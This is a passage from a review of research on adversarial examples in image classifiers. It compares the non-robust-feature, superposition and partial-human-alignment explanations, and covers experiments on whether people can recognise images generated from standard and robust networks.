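Projected gradient descent also found attacks that pointed in nearly the direction the formula predicts. The cosine similarity was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0. This agreement is weaker evidence than the table because the main toy network is linear and the formula is the gradient of the difference between two of its scores.

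A further experiment suggests why adversarial examples transfer between networks. When the evidence for different classes was statistically independent, networks with different random starting points arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When the evidence followed a strong pattern of correlations, the networks arranged the classes in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. Networks can therefore share a weakness because they learned from the same correlations, even if the data contain no fragile pattern that predicts the label.

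### Interference in image classifiers

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real classifier, so researchers have to measure superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. They applied these to ResNet-18 classifiers trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. For the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust classifiers more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, and could think of no other change that would produce this result.

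They also counted how many autoencoder features were active. In the last stage of the network, an average of 126 were active for unaltered images and 351 for images altered by projected gradient descent. This increase is what one would expect if attacks activate many unrelated features, but the weaker fast gradient sign method raised the average only to 128.

Stevinson and colleagues looked for the same structure in vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as patches. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores and varied its width. For each successful attack, they measured how far the altered pixels pushed the image towards or away from each class, and compared these shifts with the shifts predicted from the overlaps between class directions. They left out the original and target classes, which would have matched automatically. An attack that changed the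 predicted class from truck to car, for example, also lowered the horse score and raised the ship score.

On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.89 when the ten classes had to share two dimensions, and 0.16 when they had ten. A network without a narrow layer can show the same effect when trained with a strong penalty on large weights. As the penalty increased, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

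So interference shapes attacks, at least in networks with little room for features, but this doesn't establish that it makes those networks vulnerable. With an attack budget of 2/255, the transformers with the narrowest layer labelled 11.5% of attacked images correctly, and those with the widest layer 13.8%. Accuracy on unaltered images rose much more, from 57.6% to 89.1%. Stevinson and colleagues argue that low capacity alone cannot explain the vulnerability, since robustness to blur and other ordinary damage did improve with width. But widening the layer removed most of the interference between classes and still left the networks almost as easy to attack. The vulnerability must therefore come largely from something else, perhaps interference within earlier layers, which the experiment did not control. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability,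 and accept that other causes exist.

### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

If adversarial training leaves a network with fewer overlapping features, it must discard some. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that it discards the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. The two views would then describe the same process. In that process, standard training learns these features from the data, and storing them makes the network's features overlap more. Adversarial training discards them, so the remaining features interfere less.

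To test this, Elimadi used the toy network with 100 features and 20 hidden units, but decided in advance which features were robust by multiplying the values of thirty features by 6 and those of the other seventy by 0.2. Elimadi then trained standard and robust networks at four levels of feature rarity. At every level, the robust network kept the thirty strong features and dropped the seventy weak ones. The standard network kept all 100 at the two levels where features were rarest.

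The experiment's design made this clean result likely. The attack budget was 10% of the average input size, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4 in these data, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attack could therefore be several times larger than any weak feature, so a network trained against such attacks gains little from keeping one. The task also involves no labels, so the weak features are not "non-robust" in the original sense of predicting a class until an attack reverses them. Elimadi restricted the experiment to a range of rarity in which robust networks consistently drop more features than standard ones, and did not test real classifiers.

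Adversarial training does not always reduce superposition, either. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) counts a layer's "effective features" by measuring how evenly the layer's activity is spread over the features in a sparse autoencoder. The count is ten if ten features share the activity equally, and close to one if one feature dominates. The amount of superposition is this count divided by the number of units.

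In small networks that distinguished two classes of digits or clothing, adversarial training increased the number of effective features by up to a factor of two. With ten classes, it reduced the number by up to 60%. The effect also depended on network size. Among single-layer networks trained on digits, those with eight units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. In a full-width ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the deeper layers gained many.

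Bereska and colleagues conclude that robust training adds features when a network has spare capacity and removes them when it does not. This could be consistent with Gorton and Lewis's ImageNet results, since a ResNet-18 has much less spare capacity with 1,000 classes than with ten. The conclusion is harder to reconcile with the claim that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, because some networks became more robust while their superposition increased.

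### Directions in which photographs do not vary

A network's gradient can also be noisy for a reason unrelated to how many features it stores. Almost every possible grid of pixel values looks like television static. Researchers call the tiny part made up of photographs the data manifold. Some small changes to a photograph produce another plausible photograph, such as one with a slightly longer ear, but most lead off the manifold. Standard training uses only examples on the manifold, so it does little to control how the network responds elsewhere.

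Suppose an image has two pixels, which have the same brightness in every photograph. One classifier computes the score $x_1+x_2$ and another $5x_1-3x_2$. Both scores equal twice the brightness for every photograph, so the classifiers always agree on photographs and use the same information. But their gradients differ. Following the first gradient, (1, 1), brightens both pixels equally and produces another photograph. Following the second, (5, −3), brightens one pixel and darkens the other, so they no longer match. An attacker who can change each pixel by ε can change the first score by 2ε and the second by 8ε.

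In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) use this idea to explain why robust classifiers have recognisable gradients. They prove that, for very small random noise, the share of a network's sensitivity that comes from off-manifold changes equals the share of its squared gradient that points off the manifold. In the second two-pixel classifier, both shares are 94%. If changes that take an image off the manifold don't affect a network's output, its gradient must point along the manifold, towards other natural images.

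Adversarial training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but Srinivas and colleagues argue that the rest of the training goal makes it favour some directions over others. A network has to respond to some changes along the manifold to tell the classes apart, but it can ignore changes off the manifold without losing accuracy. The argument is exact for linear classifiers. A penalty on large weights confines the weights to directions in which the training images vary, and would select the first of the two-pixel classifiers.

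The support for this in real networks is experimental. Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods at different strengths, and used an autoencoder to estimate which directions lay along the manifold. The networks with little or no robust training responded more to random changes off the manifold than to changes along it. As robust training got stronger, the response to off-manifold changes fell while the response to changes along the manifold stayed about the same. Beyond a certain strength, the response to changes along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped sharply.

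The gradients changed along with this. The researchers compared them with the output of a diffusion model that indicates how to make an image more typical of the data. The similarity was highest for moderately robust networks and lower for weakly or excessively robust ones. The researchers measured similarity with an automatic method based on a neural network, so the experiment did not directly test what people recognise.

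In another experiment, Srinivas and colleagues added the letter "A" to images of handwritten digits as a distraction unrelated to the correct answer. Even the standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, though the difference was far larger in the robust network. In this simple case at least, standard training had already directed the network to the relevant part of the image.

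The account has two gaps. Srinivas and colleagues do not prove that robust training of a deep network must reduce off-manifold sensitivity first. Their estimate of the manifold may also be too narrow. An autoencoder keeps the main ways images vary and can lose faint detail, so it might treat a faint pattern that predicts the class as off-manifold noise. If so, some of what adversarial training removes would be non-robust features rather than noise.

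### Smoothness

Helland and VanHoudnos reach a related explanation from the formula for adversarial training. When the budget is small, the loss on an altered image is roughly the loss on the original plus the change multiplied by the gradient. With a limit of ε on each pixel value, the worst change adds

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\delta\cdot\nabla_x L \;=\;\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

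which is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Adversarial training therefore acts approximately like standard training plus a penalty on large gradients. The standard part places the boundaries between classes, and the penalty makes the scores change more smoothly from one image to the next. Helland and VanHoudnos suggest that recognisable gradients require both.

They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 in different ways, then started from random noise and followed each network's gradient towards a chosen class for 2,048 steps. Standard training gave images that still looked mostly like noise, although someone who knew what to look for could sometimes make out a bird or a boat. Defensive distillation, an older method that smooths a network without protecting it from attacks, gave odd patterns that mostly did not reveal the class. Direct penalties on the gradient produced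 recognisable parts, such as tyres, a mast or something like antlers. Adversarial training produced the clearest images.

Smoothness alone did not produce recognisable images. When Helland and VanHoudnos set the smoothness penalty extremely high in TRADES, a robust training method, the network labelled every image a ship, and following its gradient produced nothing meaningful. With a normal penalty, TRADES gave the most robust network of all, but its images seemed less recognisable than those from ordinary adversarial training. The researchers judged the images themselves, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

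This explanation is compatible with either view of the features. A penalty on large gradients could smooth a network's response to the same visible features. It could also stop a network from using faint features, since a network needs a large gradient to get much information from a small change in the pixels.

### Separating bugs from features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built the adversarial examples mentioned earlier, which carry no useful information about the target class. The usual attack follows the gradient towards the target class, and may add some real features of that class to the image. Turning a dog into a plane might make the image bluer, because planes often appear against the sky. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks in the same way as the one under attack. At each step, the modified attack pushed the original network towards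 the target class while keeping the other ten on the correct one.

With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this attack fooled the original network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as the usual attack. But only 0.8% of its successes carried over to a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for the usual attack. Nakkiran repeated the next-class version of the experiment with mislabelled images. A network trained on the usual adversarial examples labelled 23.7% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 2.5% for one trained on the new kind. The second network gave the next-class answer 75.9% of the time, because it had learned the visible content.

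Nakkiran also showed that a network can become fragile when the data contain no fragile patterns. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and wrong labels on 10% of the images. A simple classifier can do this and withstand changes of up to 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to flip its answer for almost every test image. The same network was robust after one pass through the training data, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

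How common such bugs are in ordinary attacks depends on the threshold used to define them. Crawford and colleagues counted an adversarial example as a bug if it changed the outputs of their four comparison networks less than a tenth as much as they differ between natural images of the two classes. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, 64.3% of successful attacks on a standard network fell below a tenth, but only 23.1% fell below a hundredth. They think that bugs and feature-based examples form a continuum.

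Their most informative result comes from sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights that still work well after small changes to them. It reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised accuracy under that attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the features that the network shared with other networks were still as easy to alter as after standard training, whereas adversarial training makes them much harder to alter.

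### Which observations separate the two views

Many of the facts researchers cite for one view fit the other equally well. Both views explain noisy gradients. Both also explain why adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, which the feature view attributes to the network losing useful patterns and the superposition view to it losing storage space. Transfer between networks also fits both views, since networks could share either non-robust features from the data or a similar arrangement of overlapping visible features. So although the test used by Crawford and colleagues can identify faults peculiar to one network, it cannot tell a non-robust feature from interference that many networks share.

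The experiments with mislabelled images favour the feature view. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the altered images contain interfering combinations of useful features, from which a new network can learn, but they did not test this. It could work in principle, since the best attack on a dog in the three-class example adds some genuine cat along with the ship. In the next-class experiment, however, any such trace of a visible feature would have to compete with the full-strength visible content of the image, which consistently indicates another answer. In the original experiment, the new network gave the correct answer for ordinary photographs more often than the next-class answer. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with larger changes, the correct answer was more common under an ℓ2 limit (33.2% to 27.3%) but less common under an ℓ∞ limit (23.7% to 40.4%). Even 23.7% is well above the 10%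 expected from guessing, so patterns other than the obvious visible ones probably carried some of the information.

Nakkiran's black and white squares and the adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing both support the view that the fault lies in the network. They show that a network can be vulnerable without non-robust features, but not that superposition is responsible, since memorising wrong labels was enough to make the network trained on the squares fragile.

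A decisive test would vary the amount of superposition in a real classifier, keeping the data and training goal the same, and then measure robustness. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that nobody has a method to do this throughout a network. The transformers with a narrow last layer come closest, and their vulnerability barely changed.

The two views also lead to different expectations about generated images. If a standard classifier relies mainly on patterns people cannot see, an image that strongly activates one of its classes need not contain anything recognisable. If it relies on visible features and the noise comes from off-manifold directions, keeping the image close to natural photographs during generation should make those features visible. They would support this view only if they came from the classifier and not from the constraint itself.

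## The case that robust classifiers see only partly as people do

The feature view and the superposition view disagree about what goes wrong in a standard network, but both treat adversarial training as a repair. Reznik and colleagues hold a third view, that adversarial training removes one difference between networks and people, the response to tiny changes, and leaves other differences in place or makes them worse. A robust network might ignore a change that makes people see a different object, or rely on a visible feature that people ignore.

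### What the training goal leaves open

The adversarial training objective covers only images within the budget ε of a training image, a set called a ball. It also assumes that every image in the ball belongs to the same class as that training image.

Suppose a single measurement separates cats from dogs. All the training cats measure 0, all the training dogs measure 10, and people call anything above 3 a dog. Robust training with a budget of 1 requires the label "cat" from −1 to 1 and "dog" from 9 to 11. A network that switches from "cat" to "dog" at 8 meets this requirement, but it labels everything between 3 and 8 "cat", where people see dogs.

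A larger budget doesn't help. With a budget of 4, the goal requires the label "cat" up to 4, so it now conflicts with people's judgement between 3 and 4. The dogs' ball starts at 6 and doesn't overlap with the cats' ball, so a network can still score 100% both on unaltered images and under attack, and neither score would reveal the conflict.

Adversarial training also protects networks less on images that differ from the training images. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) describes "blind spots", which contain images, such as slightly darkened digits, that people recognise easily and robust networks label correctly. An attacker can nevertheless turn these images into adversarial examples with little effort. About half of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images were already in blind spots.

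### Visible changes that a network ignores

In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues argued in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that robustness to small changes can make a network more vulnerable to a second kind of adversarial example. The attacker changes what the image shows, so that people would give it a new label, but the network keeps the old one. This is called excessive invariance.

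In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) tested whether robust classifiers keep their label for a handwritten digit after changes that lead people to relabel it. For each digit, an automatic method found a similar training digit of another class, aligned the two, and changed the first towards the second within a fixed limit. Forty people then labelled the results. One of the networks was mathematically guaranteed to label 87% of test digits correctly after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. It agreed with people on about 60% of the digits that the automatic method had altered within that limit, and on only 12% of those that the researchers had altered by hand. They disagreed because the network kept its original label, as guaranteed, when people saw a different digit.

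Defences against ordinary adversarial examples lowered accuracy on the new kind, so standard networks did better on this test. Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to "overly robust" features, which predict the label in the dataset but keep indicating the same label after changes large enough to alter the true class. The measurement in the cat and dog example becomes such a feature when the budget is 4.

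These were digits, though, and 0.4 is a very large budget. It lets an attacker turn any part of a black background 40% grey, which people can easily see. The result mainly shows that a budget can be too large for the data. Different training may also fix the fault. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports fairly high robustness to both kinds of adversarial example when a network trains on both at once. People had to label the training images, because the algorithm that earlier researchers had used to generate such images did not label them correctly.

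Attack budgets can also be too large for photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that labelled 74% of images correctly under AutoAttack at the usual budget of 8/255. They then took attacked images that had fooled the network and showed them to people. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original labels, so people would score only about 90% on the same test. On those images, the training goal penalises a network for answering as people do. But the images had fooled the network too, so it had not ignored the changes. The result is therefore evidence of a flaw in the training goal, not of excessive invariance in the trained network.

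In *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024) looked for excessive invariance more directly. They used a diffusion model to make small edits that turn an image into a member of another class, producing 200,000 edited images from 10,000 training images in each of two collections, CIFAR-10 and a set of photographed house numbers. Standard networks usually gave the new label. Robust networks often kept the old one, and did so more as their training budget increased. Robust networks were also more likely to misclassify an unaltered training image if a small edit could change its class.

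Yeats and colleagues conclude that many non-robust features are meaningful to people, contrary to the usual assumption. If so, adversarial training discards some visible features along with the invisible ones. The weak point is that they used standard networks, not people, to check whether the edits had worked. An edit could have passed this check partly through patterns that people can't see, in which case a robust network should ignore it. The researchers looked at some of the house numbers themselves and found that the method had sometimes failed.

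Standard networks can also ignore large visible changes. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, started from a photograph of one class, such as a goose, and moved it towards a photograph of another, such as a Scottish terrier. At each step they:

1. calculated the difference between the current image and the terrier;
2. removed the part of that difference that lay along the network's gradient, since that part would change its confidence in "goose";
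3. moved the image a short way in the remaining direction;
4. made a small correction to keep the confidence high.

The final image looked almost exactly like the terrier, but the network still labelled it a goose with high confidence. This worked on both a standard and a robust ImageNet network for every pair the researchers tried from a set of five photographs. Faint traces of the starting photograph were sometimes visible in the robust network's images.

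Compared with the terrier photograph, each of these images is an ordinary adversarial example, a picture of a dog altered slightly so that the network calls it a goose. Even so, they show that a robust network can resist changes within the budget and still have large regions where its answers make no sense to people. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that robust networks stayed confident over wide areas between such images, far beyond the changes used in training. They did not ask people to label the images, but the images show a terrier with no obvious flaws, so a survey was hardly necessary.

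### Visible features that are not part of the object

A robust network can also use different visible features than people do. For *Salient ImageNet*, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi took features from a ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. The layer before its class scores has 2,048 neurons. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they picked the five neurons that contributed most to the class score, measuring contribution as a neuron's average activation times its weight. This gave 1,160 class-neuron pairs.

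Five Mechanical Turk workers judged each pair. If at least three of them placed the feature on a separate object or in the background, Singla and Feizi counted it as spurious, meaning that it tends to appear with the object but is not part of it. This happened for 160 pairs, or 14%. Of the 232 classes, 93 had at least one spurious feature, and for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt" all five features were spurious.

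The 232 classes were not a random sample, because they included those that were easiest and hardest for networks. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the study to all 1,000 classes and found almost the same share of spurious pairs, 630 of 5,000, or 13%. The same feature could be relevant to one class and spurious for another. For example, a feature that seemed to respond to mountains was part of the object for "volcano" and "valley", but not for "marmot" or "ski".

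Most of the features that are important to this robust network are on the object, but a substantial minority are not. The study does not show that adversarial training causes this, since all the features came from one robust network. Standard networks rely on surroundings too. A standard ResNet-50 labelled 95.4% of the dataset's pictures of drakes correctly. Adding noise to regions such as the water lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6.

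Testing the effect of adversarial training requires the same measurement on both kinds of network. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, collected outlines of the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs from ten broad classes. They added noise either to the object or to the background and compared the network's accuracy in the two cases, $a_{\text{obj}}$ and $a_{\text{bg}}$. Their measure, relative foreground sensitivity, is

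$$\frac{a_{\text{bg}}-a_{\text{obj}}}{2\min(\bar a,\;1-\bar a)}$$

where $\bar a$ is the average of the two accuracies. The denominator is the largest gap possible for a network with that average, so the measure does not simply reward networks that cope badly with noise. A network that scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object gets 0.2 divided by 0.6, or 0.33. A score of zero would mean that noise does equal harm in both places.

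Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest scores of the groups tested, well below standard ResNets. The training budget made little difference. The robust ResNets were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when Moayeri and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* tested twenty adversarially trained networks, and its results suggest that the norm used to limit the perturbations in training matters. One test pasted objects onto backgrounds from other pictures of the same class or from pictures of random classes. Nine of the ten networks trained with an ℓ2 limit lost more accuracy from the random backgrounds than standard networks did, but only five of the ten trained with an ℓ∞ limit did. Of the networks the paper singles out, the most affected was a ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5,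 which lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the standard version.

A linear example explains the difference between the norms. Suppose that an object feature and a background feature both equal +1 for one class and −1 for the other. If a classifier uses only the object feature, with a weight of 1, its score is +1 or −1, and an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can shift that score by ε. If it gives each feature a weight of one half, the score is the same, but the attacker has to divide the budget between the two features and can shift the score by only 0.71ε. Using the background therefore makes the classifier more robust. Under an ℓ∞ limit the attacker can change both features by the full ε, so the shift is ε either way and the background offers no advantage. (It can still offer one if the background feature is larger in scale than the object feature.)

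The effect is modest compared with other influences. On the full Salient ImageNet collection, Singla and colleagues used a measure like the one above and found that adversarial training lowered the average score of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. Transformers averaged 0.23, compared with 0.41 for convolutional networks. *Corner Cases* (2025) also cites evidence that reliance on spurious features depends more on the training data than on the training method. Adversarial training, at least with an ℓ2 limit, seems to somewhat increase networks' existing reliance on these features.

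### Coarse and fine detail

People and networks also differ in how wide a range of detail, from coarse to fine, affects them. Vision scientists describe detail by its spatial frequency, the number of light and dark cycles that fit across an image. Spatial frequency is low for broad shapes and high for fine textures. An octave is a doubling of frequency.

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues compared 14 people from Mechanical Turk with 76 networks. Everyone sorted low-contrast grey photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. Most of the pictures contained noise from one of seven frequency bands, each an octave wide. For each band, the researchers found how much noise reduced accuracy to 50%, then fitted a bell curve to the results. The curve's width shows how wide a range of frequencies can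 disrupt recognition.

The width was 1.00 octave for people, while for networks it ranged from 2.30 octaves in a vision transformer to 5.98 in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Among ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their ℓ2 training budget, the width tended to increase with robustness, although it was greatest at a budget of 1 and the budgets went up to 5. Adversarial training made the networks more sensitive to coarse and fine noise that hardly affects people.

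Robust training is supposed to make networks resistant to changes people don't notice, but its goal did not cover even the weakest noise in the experiment. That noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 and changes a 224 × 224 colour image by about 7.8 in the ℓ2 norm, which is outside the largest training ball.

The experiment measures which frequencies can disrupt a network, and these may not be the ones it uses to recognise objects. Another method removes frequencies from the picture, and Subramanian and colleagues note that the two methods give different results even for people. They also cite earlier work in which robust networks relied mainly on coarse information. They consider this consistent with their own results, since the networks' curves were centred on low frequencies, but nobody had yet compared the two findings in detail.

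### Whether partial agreement is enough

Nearly all of this is compatible with the hypothesis, which requires a robust network to rely more than a standard one on things people can see, but not to match people. The water around a ship, for example, is as visible as the hull, and a generated picture that contains both might be easier to recognise than one with the hull alone.

This third view does not contradict the hypothesis's two claims about standard classifiers. It mostly agrees with the claim that robust classifiers use visible features, although the results of Yeats and colleagues suggest that they may also ignore some visible features. It contradicts the fourth claim, that these are the features people actually use.

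A network that shares only some of people's features may be good enough for generating recognisable pictures but a poor guide to how people would label an unusual one. Recognisable pictures are weak evidence for the fourth claim. In the cat and dog example, a researcher who pushes an image towards "dog" until the network is confident will end up past 8. People start seeing a dog at 3, so they will also call the picture a dog, and the test will miss the disagreement between 3 and 8. Finding such disagreements requires images designed to expose them, such as model metamers, which barely change a network's internal activity, or controversial stimuli, which two models confidently label differently.

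## Whether people recognise images generated from each kind of classifier

If robust classifiers rely on features people can see and standard classifiers on features they cannot, people should find it easier to name images generated from robust classifiers. Researchers have tested this by generating images from both kinds of classifier and asking people online what the images show. People recognise more of the images from robust classifiers. How many they recognise depends on the labels they can choose from, and on whether the images show features that raise a classifier's score or features the classifier is insensitive to.

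### Generating an image from a classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, generated images from a robust network as follows:

1. Choose a class, such as "container ship".
2. From the training photographs of that class, calculate the average of each pixel value and how the values vary together.
3. Draw a random image with the same average and the same pattern of variation. This starting image, or seed, has roughly the right colours and layout but no clear object.
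4. Use projected gradient descent to lower the loss for the chosen class, keeping the image within a fixed ℓ2 distance of the seed.

In symbols, the generated sample is

$$x=\underset{\|x'-x_0\|_2\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\;L(\theta,x',y),\qquad x_0\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu_y,\Sigma_y)$$

where $x_0$ is the seed, and $\mu_y$ and $\Sigma_y$ are the average and the variation from step 2. Attackers use the same search, but they start from a photograph instead of a blur.

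To test recognition, researchers show people images generated from standard and robust classifiers, ask them to choose a label for each from a fixed list, and count how often they choose the intended class. The accuracy expected from random guessing is one divided by the number of labels. Researchers also show people ordinary photographs in the same way to estimate the best accuracy they could reach.

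Santurkar and colleagues measured the quality of their images automatically. One measure, the Inception Score, is high when another network labels each image confidently and the labels vary across images. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator, and 332 for real photographs. On CIFAR-10, they scored 7.5, below BigGAN's 9.2. Another measure, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, and lower values are better. By this measure, the classifier's ImageNet images were much worse than BigGAN's (36.0 against 7.4).

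Santurkar and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too. An image could therefore get a high Inception Score because of patterns that only networks respond to, so the score can't replace a test with people.

A network does not have to be very accurate to generate good images. The robust network behind the ImageNet samples labelled only 45% of photographs correctly. But adversarial training did not always help. Santurkar and colleagues also tried to turn horses into zebras with classifiers trained only to tell the two apart. This worked with an ℓ2 limit in training but failed with an ℓ∞ limit, apparently because that classifier had learned to rely on the background.

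The seed could also affect a recognition test. A seed for "container ship" may already have blue in the lower half, which would help people choose "ship" from a short list. A fair test therefore needs the same seeds for both kinds of network, or seeds of pure noise.

### Images that fool standard networks

Researchers had generated images from standard networks long before robust ones were common. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced "fooling images", which looked meaningless to people but which networks assigned to familiar classes with up to 99.99% confidence. They made many of these images with an evolutionary algorithm, which randomly varies an image and keeps the versions with the highest class score. Some were regular patterns of repeated lines and shapes. Others, made by varying the pixels directly, looked like television static.

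Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether these images were meaningless to people. They told participants on Mechanical Turk that a machine had labelled each picture, and asked them to guess the machine's label. In one version of the task, they asked only, "What is this?" All the networks were standard, so the experiments do not compare the two kinds of classifier, but they do provide evidence about whether images from a standard network contain anything people can see.

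Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, went back to the data and calculated the average agreement in each experiment:

| Images | Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 patterns | Choose between the network's label and a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
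| The same 48 | Choose between the network's top two labels | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| The same 48 | Guess the network's label from a list of 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| The same 48 | Answer "What is this?" from a list of 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| 8 static-like images | Match each label to one of the eight images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

The two measures give very different impressions. In the two tasks with 48 labels, participants counted as agreeing with the network if they matched it on at least two of the 48 images. Half of those who matched it on exactly one image also counted. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing by this rule. None of the 335 people who did these tasks matched the network on even half of the images.

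Still, average agreement was well above chance in every row. Even the static seems to contain something visible. Zhou and Firestone note that a close look often reveals a small object near the centre. Participants also got better at matching the static to labels as they went along.

### What the labels and images do to the result

The table contains a puzzle. Suppose that people either recognise an image or pick a label at random. If p is the observed rate and c the chance rate, the share of images they really recognise is

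$$r=\frac{p-c}{1-c}$$

For the same 48 patterns, this gives 48% when people choose between two labels and 8% when they choose from 48, and these figures cannot both be right. Choosing from 48 labels is more tiring, which might explain part of the gap, but the more likely reason is that people rule out labels without recognising anything. They prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" for a round golden blob, but would have no reason to think of a bagel without the list.

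Ruling out labels can raise a recognition rate considerably. If an image is an orange blob whose colour rules out 12 of 16 labels, someone who guesses among the other four will be right 25% of the time, four times the chance rate of 6.25%.

Dujmović and colleagues tested this by changing the labels, offering four for each of ten patterns. When the three wrong labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. Another group chose from labels that all shared some visible feature with the image. For a glowing orange curve that the network classified as a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. This group chose the network's label only 28.5% of the time, barely above the chance rate of 25%.

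This test may be too strict. The researchers picked the confusable labels by eye, and people could also do badly on a reasonable drawing of a wolf if the other choices were a husky, a coyote and a jackal. But the network had classified the image as a volcano with more than 99% confidence, out of 1,000 classes that included the lighter, the missile and the lamp. People could not use whatever made it so confident to tell those four apart.

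The choice of images matters just as much. One of the 48 patterns, labelled "chainlink fence", simply looks like a chain-link fence, while agreement on 21 others was at or below chance. A few easy images can account for a whole result. If everyone recognised four of the 48 images and guessed blindly on the other 44, average agreement would be 10.2%, almost exactly what Zhou and Firestone's participants achieved. (The real answers were less extreme, with partial agreement on many images.)

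Nguyen and colleagues made five images for each class. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the class, then asked new participants to label those images by choosing between the class name and random alternatives. Participants agreed with the network much more often than chance on the images that looked most like their class and less often than chance on those that looked least like it, although the network was equally confident about both. A recognition rate therefore means little unless the researchers chose the images at random or by a rule fixed in advance.

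### Static made by following the gradient

Dujmović and colleagues ran an experiment with a generation procedure similar to the one described above. They started from random pixels and followed the gradients of two standard networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18, until each network confidently assigned the image to a class. Participants saw three of these images together with photographs of the class, and picked the image that matched. Participants did no better than chance, either on average or for any single image.

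This is strong evidence that a standard network can assign high confidence to a class that people cannot see in the image at all, but weaker evidence about how the network labels photographs, because standard training does little to control its response to images so unlike photographs.

The result also depends heavily on how the images are made. These images and the evolved static in the table both came from standard networks and looked like noise, but only the evolved static contained cues that people could use. The tasks also differed, since participants chose from three images in one and eight in the other.

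It is unclear whether standard networks use features that people cannot see. Zhou and Firestone argue that some adversarial changes are invisible only because of the limits of human eyes, or even of computer screens, and so reveal little about how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that eyesight is the main explanation. On this view, networks often use features that people see but ignore. The same algorithm produced some images that people could match to labels and others that they could not, and there is no obvious reason why only the second group should depend on detail too fine to see. Other attacks fool networks by visibly changing an object's colour or angle.

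In a further experiment, Dujmović and colleagues collected 20 images to which at least nine of ten standard networks gave the same label with high confidence. These images made no more sense to people than the earlier ones, which suggests that the peculiarities of a single network were not to blame. Much as before, participants chose the networks' label more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but slightly less often than chance when the alternatives were easy to confuse with it. Participants agreed with one another more than they agreed with the networks, so they were not clicking at random.

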